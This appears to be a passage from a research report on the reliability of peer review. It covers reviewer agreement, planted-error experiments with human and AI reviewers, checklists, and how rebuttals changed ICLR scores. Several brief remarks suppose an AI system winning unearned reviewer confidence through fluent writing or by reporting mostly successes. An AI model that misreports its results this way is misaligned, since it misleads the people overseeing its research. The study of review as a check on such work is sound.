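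Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the grant panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 experienced reviewers assess applications from a set of 25. They found no agreement among reviewers in either the scores or the written critiques, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that reviewers were consistent in their own scoring but differed in how they converted a number of weaknesses into a score. Correcting for strictness might reduce that difference, but it would not make reviewers notice the same weaknesses.

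In the same experiment, discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, because each panel had settled on its own view. According to Pier (2017), this happens as members build a shared understanding of the criteria as well as of the application.

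Beygelzimer and colleagues found that discussion did little to increase agreement between the 2021 NeurIPS committees either. A panel's agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same verdict reached separately by the same number of people.

The NIH result is open to a serious statistical objection. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had funded all of the applications, some immediately and others after revision. As with the citations of accepted papers, a narrow range of quality lowers the correlation even if the reviewers are just as good. If NIH had funded exactly the best fifth of its applications, the variance of quality among them would be about 0.22 instead of 1. Reviewers with the NeurIPS noise of 2.45 would then have a correlation of 0.22/(0.22 + 2.45), or 0.08, which matches the experiment. Real funding decisions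 are less accurate and would leave a wider range of quality, so this may not be the full explanation. But the experiment shows only that reviewers could not rank good applications consistently, not that they would fail to recognise bad ones.

The Norwegian data show the same problem with such coefficients. Kavli Trust reviewers' scores differed from an application's mean score by an average of one point on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.54 for the Foundation Dam. Yet Kavli had the higher intraclass correlation, 0.26 against 0.18, because its scores covered a much wider range. If reviewers give nearly every application a 5, they will agree closely without distinguishing between applications.

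Some studies do find high agreement between reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* is one of them. It analyses a European Union fellowship programme in which about three experts assess each proposal, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may partly explain the agreement. This programme is hard to compare with the others because the procedures and statistics differ.

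### Confident and expert reviewers

There is little sign that confident reviewers are more reliable, so the case for giving their scores more weight is weak. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the average confidence of each paper's reviewers with the spread of their scores. The correlation was only 0.02, so confident reviewers disagreed about as much as hesitant ones. The comparison appears to leave out papers with an average confidence below 3 out of 5, where a difference might have been easier to see.

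Confidence also seems to depend partly on the paper. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average confidence in their reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.39. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers. Among accepted papers, confidence correlated with citations at 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the quality score. Clear writing could explain both results, but so could a popular topic, which more reviewers understand and more researchers later cite. If clarity is the reason, an AI system that writes fluently could make reviewers more confident without making its claims more accurate. Neither conference checked confidence against known errors, so these results do not show whether confident reviewers are more often right.

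Choosing reviewers for their expertise does not reliably increase agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement was higher among specialists than among general panel members, by about 15% of the average, although they had expected it to be lower. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and expertise made no difference. Part of the gap between the poorer and the best applications is arithmetic, as it was with the rejections at NeurIPS. Experts may disagree because each notices something different, which would make a panel of them more useful for finding errors.

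### What authors know about their own papers

Authors are poor at predicting decisions on their own papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS 2021 authors how likely each of their papers was to be accepted. They told the authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median of the 9,907 answers was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8%. Forecasts of up to 35% were quite accurate. Above that, a higher forecast did not mean a higher chance of acceptance.

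Rastogi and colleagues scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who answered 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19. Men scored 0.40 and women 0.44, and even authors whom NeurIPS had invited to be area chairs or senior area chairs scored 0.33. Authors gave forecasts for only about 27% of author–paper pairs, and some may have overstated their papers' chances in case their answers leaked. They were also predicting reviewers' decisions, so an author could have judged a paper's quality correctly and still made a poor forecast.

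Rankings are harder to inflate because an author cannot put every paper first. Even so, when NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time, about as often as co-authors disagreed about how to rank their joint papers.

Su and colleagues tested whether authors' rankings of their own papers could improve review scores. At ICML in 2023, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. The method, called the Isotonic Mechanism, changes the scores as little as possible to make them fit the author's ranking. Suppose an author's four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third above the second. The method keeps the 8 and the 3 and gives both middle papers 5.5, the average of 7 and 4.

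To test it, they picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the rankings, and compared the result with the average score from the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. Two other ways of combining co-authors' rankings reduced it by 19% and 23%.

Some of this improvement may come from averaging noisy scores rather than from what authors know, because averaging can reduce error even when the ranking is worthless. If an author has two papers, and quality has a variance of 1 and the noise in each review a variance of 2.45, as in the model above, ranking the papers by coin toss would reduce the squared error by about 15%. The reduction would be about 10% on the measure used at ICML, which also includes noise in the comparison scores. The test also compares scores only with other reviewers' scores, so it cannot show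 that the adjusted scores are closer to the truth.

Citations provide a separate test of authors' rankings and review scores. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) followed the ICML papers for 16 months and found that authors' top-ranked papers received twice as many citations as their lowest-ranked ones. They concluded that rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first but reviewers had scored below their other submissions. The upper quartile, which one extreme paper barely affects, was 21 citations for top-ranked papers and 15 for lowest-ranked ones, and it was the same for the papers with the highest and lowest final review scores. The evidence is stronger for rejected papers, where authors' top-ranked papers averaged 12.4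 citations and their lowest-ranked 6.4, compared with 10.0 and 9.2 for the papers with the highest and lowest final scores.

Rastogi and colleagues object that the method treats an author's ranking as correct, although co-authors often disagree. Authors at ICML also knew that their rankings would not affect decisions, and only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it did affect them. A supervisor might then favour a student's paper. An AI system could easily rank thousands of its own papers, but the ranking would help only if it contained accurate information that the reviewers lacked.

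ICML adopted a limited version in 2026, which its integrity chairs describe in a blog post (Su and Su, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*). The conference adjusts the scores using authors' rankings and alerts area chairs to papers whose scores change a lot. The area chairs can then reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer. They cannot see whether the score went up or down, so they do not learn whether the authors think more or less of the paper than the reviewers do.

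## What reviewers notice and what they miss

### Planted errors at medical journals

Reviewers' scores do not show how many of a paper's errors they found. Godlee and colleagues (1998) measured this in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* by adding eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sending it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average, and 16% mentioned none.

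The trial's main purpose was to test two reforms: hiding the authors' names from reviewers and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither improved detection. Reviewers in the different groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Hiding the names did seem to affect the verdicts, as reviewers who did not know the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection.

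A low count doesn't always mean that a reviewer missed the other errors. Trisha Greenhalgh reviewed a paper for the British Medical Journal (BMJ) without knowing that it contained eight planted errors. In a later letter to Times Higher Education, she wrote that she had told the editors the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. Her verdict was right, but her review would count as finding three errors at most.

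A later trial at the BMJ recorded both the errors reviewers found and their verdicts on the papers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised them, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the papers to reviewers one at a time, several months apart. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some received a self-taught course and the rest had no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a second analysis of the same trial, reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is a detection rate of 29% to 33%.

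Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns participants to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The error is a good reason to reject a paper, but reviewers who reject papers may also read them more carefully. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to find most major errors, especially those about a study's context.

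Reviewers were better at recommending rejection than at finding errors. All three papers deserved rejection, and 76% of untrained reviewers recommended it for the second one, even though they found only 2.13 of its nine major errors on average. A paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to find something serious. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 95% when there are nine but only 29% when there is one. A paper that is sound except for one wrong step is therefore a much harder test than the BMJ's, on which about a quarter of untrained reviewers still gave the wrong verdict.

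Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors for a while. On the second paper, two to three months after the training, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, each nearly one more than the untrained group. About six months later, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, with 3.37 and 3.18 errors against 2.71, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each reviewer's performance on the first paper. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed, so the later averages probably overstate how well reviewers detect errors.

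The effect on verdicts lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. The trial cannot show whether the course made reviewers more accurate or just harsher, because it included no sound papers.

A review of the evidence, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined this trial with three others, covering 616 reviewers in total. Training had no overall effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although results varied widely between the trials and many reviewers had dropped out. The review also found that BMJ reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper with training and 109 without. Both figures are close to the two hours per review that Arbuzov and colleagues assumed for machine learning conferences.

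The number of errors reviewers find also depends on the paper's result. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a study in which Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions were identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive one. If reviewers are less careful when a result looks like a success, an AI system that reports mostly successes will get less scrutiny than it should.

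### What several reviewers catch together

If each reviewer has a 29% chance of catching an error, the obvious remedy is to use more reviewers. Three independent reviewers would all miss the error 36% of the time (0.71³), so at least one would catch it 64% of the time. With eight, at least one would catch it 94% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic, because 29% is an average over easy and hard errors. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer has a 53% chance of catching each easy error and a 5% chance of catching each hard one. The average is still 29%, but three reviewers would catch 90% of the easy errors and only 14% of the hard ones, or 52% overall.

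| Independent reviewers | Errors caught if all are equally hard | Errors caught if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 52% |
| 8 | 94% | 67% |
| 22 | 99.9% | 84% |

If p is the chance that a reviewer catches a particular error, the chance that two reviewers both miss an error is (1 − average p)² plus the variance of p across errors. In the example, that is 0.504 + 0.058 = 0.562. The variance can't be negative, so any variation in difficulty makes it more likely that both reviewers miss the same error.

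After eight reviewers in this example, almost all the remaining errors are hard ones that each reviewer had only a 5% chance of catching. A ninth reviewer of the same kind would add little, so it would make more sense to look for errors in a different way.

### A checklist for incomplete reporting

One alternative is to tell reviewers exactly what to look for. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested COBPeer, an online tool they based on CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. After a short online course, each used the tool to check one manuscript and was asked to take no more than 30 minutes.

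The tool covers eight areas of reporting, such as harms and how the trial concealed which group the next participant would join. A ninth question is whether the authors changed the trial's main outcome after registering it. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers judged the same manuscripts, and their judgments served as the correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues then compared the junior researchers with the journals' own reviewers (an average of 2.5 per manuscript), using the reports those reviewers had already written.

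The junior researchers detected 86% of the incompletely reported areas, and the journals' reviewers detected 20%. For changes to the main outcome, the figures were 61% and 11%. But the junior researchers also raised more false alarms, objecting to 39% of the completely reported areas, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers.

Even so, the junior researchers' objections were more often right. Across all nine questions they raised 593 objections, of which 59% were correct. The journals' reviewers raised 211, of which 38% were correct. Since 39% of all the answers were inadequate, objecting to answers at random would have been right about as often as the journals' reviewers were.

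The tool worked best on questions with a definite answer. For trial registration, the junior researchers caught 89% of the problems and raised false alarms in only 5% of the manuscripts without a registration problem. For harms, they caught 97% of the problems but also objected to 92% of the manuscripts that reported harms properly, so that question was not much use for telling good reporting from bad.

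This was not a randomised comparison of the tool with ordinary review. The junior researchers had only one task, while the journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper and nobody had asked them to comment on each area. Incomplete reporting is also different from error, since a sound trial can have a poor report.

### What two committees noticed in the same papers

No complete list of the problems in the NeurIPS papers exists, so Liu and colleagues used the overlap between reviewers to estimate how much each reviewer had left out. They used the 298 papers from the 2021 duplicate-review experiment whose reviews are public. Most papers had seven or eight reviewers across their two committees. A language model, Grok 4.5, split the 2,319 reviews into comments and identified which ones made the same point. A paper's reviewers raised an average of 27 distinct issues, and 81% of the issues were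 raised by only one reviewer.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a few surveys. If most of the species they find appear in only one survey, they have probably missed many others. Liu and colleagues applied one of the ecologists' formulas, known as Chao2, to reviewers and issues:

estimated total = S + ((m − 1)/m) × f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1))

Here S is the number of distinct issues that m reviewers raised, f₁ is the number that exactly one reviewer raised, and f₂ is the number that exactly two raised. Suppose eight reviewers raise 27 issues, including 22 that only one reviewer raised and three that exactly two raised. The formula gives 27 + (7/8) × (22 × 21)/8, or about 78.

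Liu and colleagues estimate that the same pool of reviewers would eventually raise about 90 issues with a typical paper. On average, one reviewer raises 6.4% of the estimated total, a committee of three or four raises 18%, and all of a paper's reviewers together raise 31%.

These percentages are sensitive to mistakes by the language model. If it failed to match one pair of comments in the example above, there would seem to be 28 issues, with 24 raised by only one reviewer and two raised by two. The estimated total would rise from about 78 to almost 110. But the formula tends to underestimate the total when some issues are much harder to notice than others.

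The 6.4% also doesn't measure how often reviewers detect errors, because the issues include praise, requests for more experiments and small complaints about presentation. Reviewers may have noticed many of these and decided not to mention them.

The comparison between committees does not require an estimate of unseen issues. Only 11.9% of the comments by one committee's reviewers had an exact counterpart in the other committee's reviews, and 34.3% had a counterpart when pairs in which one comment was more specific than the other were included. General judgments, such as that a method lacked novelty, overlapped more often (40%) than concrete claims that a reader could check in the paper (31%).

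Liu and colleagues classed 18.2% of the reviewers' 5,527 concrete claims as false alarms. They gave Grok 4.5 the text of 101 papers and asked it to check the claims. The model could mark a claim as refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence, and a program then confirmed that the quotation appeared there.

The true rate of false alarms could be lower, because the model checked the final versions of accepted papers, not the submissions that the reviewers had read. If a reviewer complained about a missing experiment and the authors then added it, the model could count a justified complaint as refuted. Complaints that something was missing made up 89% of the refuted claims. But the true rate could also be higher, because the model did not count partial or unclear cases as refuted.

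Liu and colleagues tested the model on 50 invented criticisms, and it judged 48 correctly. These were easy cases, though, because each criticism claimed that a paper lacked a particular sentence, and the model checked it against either the paper that contained the sentence or an unrelated one. The model also could confirm only criticisms that something was missing, so the method cannot establish that a reviewer was right about a wrong table entry or a faulty proof step. The method therefore shows little about how often reviewers find the most serious kinds of error.

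A criticism that both committees made was no more likely to be correct than one that only one committee made. Yet area chairs were much more likely to mention a criticism in their written decisions when several reviewers shared it. They mentioned 5.7% of the criticisms that one reviewer raised, 27.1% of those that two raised, and 56.5% of those that three or more raised. They were about as likely to mention refuted criticisms as correct ones.

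Area chairs can take an issue into account without writing it down, and they presumably mention fatal errors more often than minor complaints. Still, favoring shared criticisms is a bad way to find rare errors. If three independent reviewers each have a 29% chance of catching an error, as in the earlier calculation, then in 68% of the cases where anyone catches it, only one reviewer does. A committee benefits from having three reviewers only if someone follows up on objections that only one of them raised.

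### A checklist learned from past reviews

Liu and colleagues also turned the reviews into a checklist. If scores differ partly because reviewers notice different things, asking them all the same questions should bring their scores closer together. The danger is that everyone concentrates on the checklist and neglects whatever is not on it. For a committee of N reviewers, the two effects add up as follows:

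mean squared error = variance/N + bias²

The variance measures how much individual reviewers' scores for the same paper differ. The bias is how far the checklist shifts the average score that all eligible reviewers would give. Adding reviewers reduces the variance term in the average score's error but not the bias term, so a checklist helps only if it reduces the variance term by more than the squared bias it adds. Checklists are therefore most useful for small committees.

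Liu and colleagues chose the questions by grouping about 15,000 concrete claims from the NeurIPS reviews into a hierarchy, from broad questions, such as whether a paper's comparisons with other methods were adequate, down to questions about particular datasets. Reviewers agree on very broad questions even when they are discussing different papers, while very narrow ones hardly ever come up twice. The best compromise was a list of 100 questions, because at that level agreement between reviewers of the same paper most exceeded agreement between reviewers of different papers.

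The checklist was tested mainly on simulated reviewers, which were language models. On 30 NeurIPS papers, a single reviewer's mean squared error fell from 0.82 without the checklist to 0.21 with it, of which 0.14 was variance and 0.07 was squared bias. For three reviewers, the error is therefore 0.82/3 = 0.27 without the checklist and 0.14/3 + 0.07 = 0.12 with it, a reduction of more than half. With about ten reviewers, the advantage disappears. On ICLR papers, the squared bias was 0.16, so the checklist reduced the error of three reviewers by only 21% and stopped helping at five.

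The simulation's design probably exaggerates the benefit. Each simulated reviewer without the checklist looked at one narrow group of concerns, while each reviewer with it went through all 100 questions. Real reviewers also focus narrowly, but their concerns don't fall so neatly into one group. NeurIPS's existing 2021 checklist also did nearly as well, with an error of 0.14 for four reviewers, compared with 0.10 for the new checklist.

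In a small study, 20 people each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers. For one of the sets, they also received the checklist with a language model's answers for each paper. Without the checklist, they ordered 48% of the pairs differently from NeurIPS's average ratings, which is about what guessing would produce. With it, they did so for 22%. Each person ranked three pairs under each condition, so this is a drop from about 29 pairs out of 60 to 13.

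The improvement is large, but the study used only six papers. It also doesn't show whether the checklist's questions helped participants notice more or whether participants simply adopted the opinion in the language model's answers. Both the simulation and this study measured closeness to other reviewers' scores, so an error that every reviewer misses would not count against the checklist.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

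Planting errors in papers is a more direct test, and researchers have now tested AI reviewers this way, much as the BMJ tested its reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, and the models found nearly all of the errors. Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

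The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Litvak tested them between March and June 2026, and some of the models have since been upgraded.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the most favourable. A careful reviewer should ask about this, but no system flagged it. A checklist might help, since COBPeer helped people find this kind of gap.

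The seven errors that all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking missed also show that the systems' misses were far from independent. If each system had missed errors independently at its own rate, all eleven would have missed the same error only about once in 6,500 errors. They did so seven times in 100. Some errors were hard for every system, as in the last column of the earlier table.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems together made 3,641. Many of the other comments may be justified, because the original papers had faults of their own, but nobody checked. Anyone who pooled all the reviews would have to work through more than 360 comments per paper, including duplicates. GPT-5.5's 71% is also not comparable with the BMJ reviewers' 29%, because the papers and errors were different and people do not write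 fifty comments on a paper.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers detected errors and how often they raised false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors were of four types: mathematical errors, numerical errors, misrepresented citations and general problems such as contradictions. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The AI reviewers read three altered copies of each paper, with at most four errors in each, and one unaltered copy to test for false alarms.

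The table gives results for some of the twelve systems. Three of the models received either a single sentence asking for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. GPT-5.5 also received a 471-word prompt listing the kinds of error to look for. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines several models, checks calculations by computer and reads the papers that a submission cites.

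| AI reviewer | Astrophysics: errors detected | Astrophysics: false alarms | Machine learning: errors detected | Machine learning: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full instructions | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
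| Claude Code, full instructions | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

The prompt mattered a great deal, and a higher detection rate sometimes came with more false alarms. On the astrophysics papers, the 471-word prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate by 8 percentage points over the single-sentence prompt but doubled its false alarm rate. Judged only by detected errors, the 471-word prompt would look better than the full instructions, which produced a fifth as many false alarms per objection.

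Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to detect in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, Claude Code and two of the models with full instructions each caught 58–60%, slightly more than Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models could already recall enough of the machine learning literature to spot many of the errors without looking anything up.

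Some serious problems were harder to find than trivial ones. Among the general problems in the machine learning papers, the systems that detected more than a handful of errors caught 71% of the subtle ones, such as typos and small changes of notation. They caught only 45% of those at the next level of severity, which included methods that didn't match the results and references to checks that appeared nowhere else in the paper. People overseeing AI-produced research would want a reviewer to catch an invented check far more than a typo.

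The false-alarm figures are less certain than the detection rates. They give the share of clearly wrong objections among those a system raised to the unaltered papers, leaving out ambiguous cases. A panel of language models judged the general objections, but its members agreed only moderately, and no person checked their verdicts. For detection, one of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions on a single paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the reviewer had missed.

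Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general objections. However, Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to decide which objections were false, which may have favoured Skepthical.

In astrophysics, whether Skepthical caught an error had a correlation of only 0.27 with whether Claude Code, given the full instructions, caught it. This correlation and the systems' separate detection rates imply that the two together would catch about 83% of the errors. That is clearly better than Skepthical's 71% alone, but below the 89% expected if their detections were independent.

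## How rebuttals change scores at ICLR

After a reviewer reports an error, the authors may show that the criticism is wrong, fix the problem, or persuade the reviewer to drop a valid objection. ICLR provides the most data on these exchanges because it publishes reviews, replies and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

### How many scores changed

ICLR's website shows only the latest version of each review, so a reviewer who changes a score overwrites the old one. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, therefore used scores saved at two points in 2024 and 2025, when the conference released the reviews and after the rebuttal period. These scores come from an archive that Yang, Wei and Pei (2025) describe in *Paper Copilot*. Technical problems left fewer than 5% of papers without a first score.

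Researchers who have only the final scores can draw the wrong conclusions. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) tested how well four language models could predict a review's score from its original text. The model that best predicted the first scores was not the one that best predicted the scores after rebuttal.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both scores | 26,878 | 46,353 |
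| Score rose | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| Score fell | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Score stayed the same | 81.3% | 75.5% |
| Papers whose average rose | 42.0% | 50.8% |
| Acceptance rate if the average rose | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Acceptance rate if it stayed the same | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Acceptance rate if it fell | 6.4% | 8.0% |

The share of papers whose average score rose is more than twice the share of reviews whose score rose, because most papers have four reviews and one higher score is enough to raise the average. If the 2025 increases had been spread at random, about 65% (1 − 0.769⁴) of papers with four reviews would have had at least one. Only 51% of papers rose, so the increases were concentrated in certain papers. Those papers may have had better answers to the criticism, or their reviewers may have followed one another in raising scores.

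Most score changes were near the acceptance line. Reviewers chose from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, where 5 is just below the line and 6 just above it. The most common change was from 5 to 6, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5.

About 88% of the papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 had seen their scores rise during the rebuttal period. The average score across all papers also rose, from 4.78 to 5.15, so the increases alone don't show that rebuttals got these papers accepted. Because places are limited, acceptance depends on how a paper ranks against the others. Kargaran and colleagues therefore ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttal period. Nearly 20% of those that started in the top 30%, roughly the share that ICLR accepts, had dropped out of it by the end. For the top 5% the figure was over 40%, and for the top half it was about 10%. Ties probably account for some of this. An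 average of four scores on a coarse scale can take few different values, so one reviewer's change can move a paper past hundreds of others.

By comparison, a second committee at NeurIPS rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. The conferences and measures differ, but the choice of reviewers seems to affect a paper's outcome more than the rebuttal does.

### What predicted a change

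Kargaran and colleagues sampled 4,000 papers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the exchanges between reviewers and authors to find out which replies went with higher scores. It recorded whether the authors answered each weakness or question in a review, whether they agreed with the reviewer, and how they argued. Replies backed by evidence included new experiments, technical details, citations and references to results already in the paper. Vague replies included repeated claims, unspecific promises and evasions. Two of the researchers labelled ten papers by hand, and GPT-4o matched their labels 81% of the time.

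They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which gives each factor a separate weight for a rise, a fall and no change. Each outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of the sum of the factors, weighted for that outcome. Increasing a factor by one unit therefore multiplies the odds of a rise, compared with no change, by e^(rise weight − no-change weight). The table shows the main weights, with all factors normalised, and the last column gives that multiplier.

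| Factor | Rise | Fall | No change | Effect on the odds of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first score | −1.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 | × 0.34 |
| Average first score from the other reviewers | 0.55 | −0.56 | 0.01 | × 1.72 |
| Number of messages from the reviewer | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.37 | × 1.77 |
| Reply backed by evidence | 0.23 | −0.03 | −0.20 | × 1.54 |
| Vague reply | −0.29 | 0.03 | 0.26 | × 0.58 |

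The reviewer's own first score was the strongest predictor of how their score changed, partly because a score of 1 or 10 can move in only one direction. The other reviewers' scores were the next strongest predictor, and reviewers tended to move towards them.

Reviewers who joined the discussion were more likely to change their scores in either direction. In 2025, reviewers joined the discussion for 87% of the reviews whose scores rose, 66% of those whose scores fell, and 39% of those whose scores stayed the same. An unchanged score therefore often comes from a reviewer who never answered the authors, and is weak evidence that the reviewer considered the reply and found it unconvincing. Reviewers who raise a score also often write to say so, which explains part of the link between messages and higher scores.

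Reviewers rarely raised a score if the authors hadn't replied. The published counts for 2025 imply that about 30% of review scores rose when authors took part in the discussion and about 4% when they did not. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents similar data for ICLR 2022, which give 23% and 3%. Authors are less likely to reply when the reviews leave little chance of acceptance, so the gap overstates the effect of replying.

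The type of reply mattered too, though its effect is harder to estimate. Replies backed by evidence were associated with score increases, and vague or evasive replies with no change. But the regression weight for vague replies varied by about half its size across ten runs. Oddly, in the finer categories, replies that just said "we agree" or "we disagree" were associated with increases. This doesn't show that bare agreement helps, because GPT-4o also counted these replies as vague, so their positive weight partly offsets the negative weight for vague replies.

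The regression predicted changes only moderately well. The F1 score measures its accuracy by combining the share of predicted rises that were real with the share of real rises it predicted. F1 was 0.59 for rises, 0.76 for unchanged scores and 0.18 for falls, an average of 0.51, compared with 0.33 for random guesses. With falls and unchanged scores merged into one class, the average was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for random guesses.

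Earlier attempts to predict whether reviewers would change their scores gained very little from the text of the reply. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The average F1 was 0.53 using only the reviewers' scores and 0.54 after adding the reply's length, politeness, specificity and other features. The reply mattered slightly more for borderline papers. Given a review whose score rose and one whose score didn't, Huang and colleagues' model for ICLR 2022 ranked the first higher 77.0% of the time using scores alone and 77.4% of the time using everything they knew about the paper and the reply.

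These features were crude, however. For example, Huang and colleagues counted polite phrases, so longer replies would tend to count as more polite. Neither model included a measure of whether a reply was correct.

The influence of other reviewers' scores is also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues called it "peer pressure", but a reviewer might change a score because another review contained a good argument. In *Additional Notes*, Gao, Eger and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish such persuasion from mere conformity. Scores alone can prompt a change, as in one experiment where 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of invented reviewers.

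Good papers have better answers available, so none of this shows that a better reply causes a higher score. Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper lacks a comparison with an older method. If the comparison is in the appendix, the authors can point to it, and GPT-4o will classify the reply as backed by evidence. If they never ran the comparison, they may be able to do little more than promise to run it. The score is more likely to rise in the first case, but because of the research rather than how the authors argued.

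The labels may exaggerate the link because GPT-4o read whole conversations, including what the reviewer wrote after the reply. If the reviewer answered that the new results resolved the concern, GPT-4o may have been more likely to classify the reply as evidence.

### Why fewer decisions change than scores

Organisers and researchers at other conferences have also counted changes, though not always in the same way. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) collected several of the earlier figures in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*.

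| Conference | What changed | Estimated effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% of review scores | – |
| ACL 2018 | 13% of review scores | About 6.6% of papers |
| CHI 2020 (human–computer interaction) | The average score of 59% of papers with a rebuttal | About 3.7% of papers |
| ICML 2020 | 43% of reviewers updated their review, but not necessarily the score | – |
| ICLR 2022 | 19% of review scores | – |
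| EMNLP 2025 (language processing) | 30% of review scores | – |

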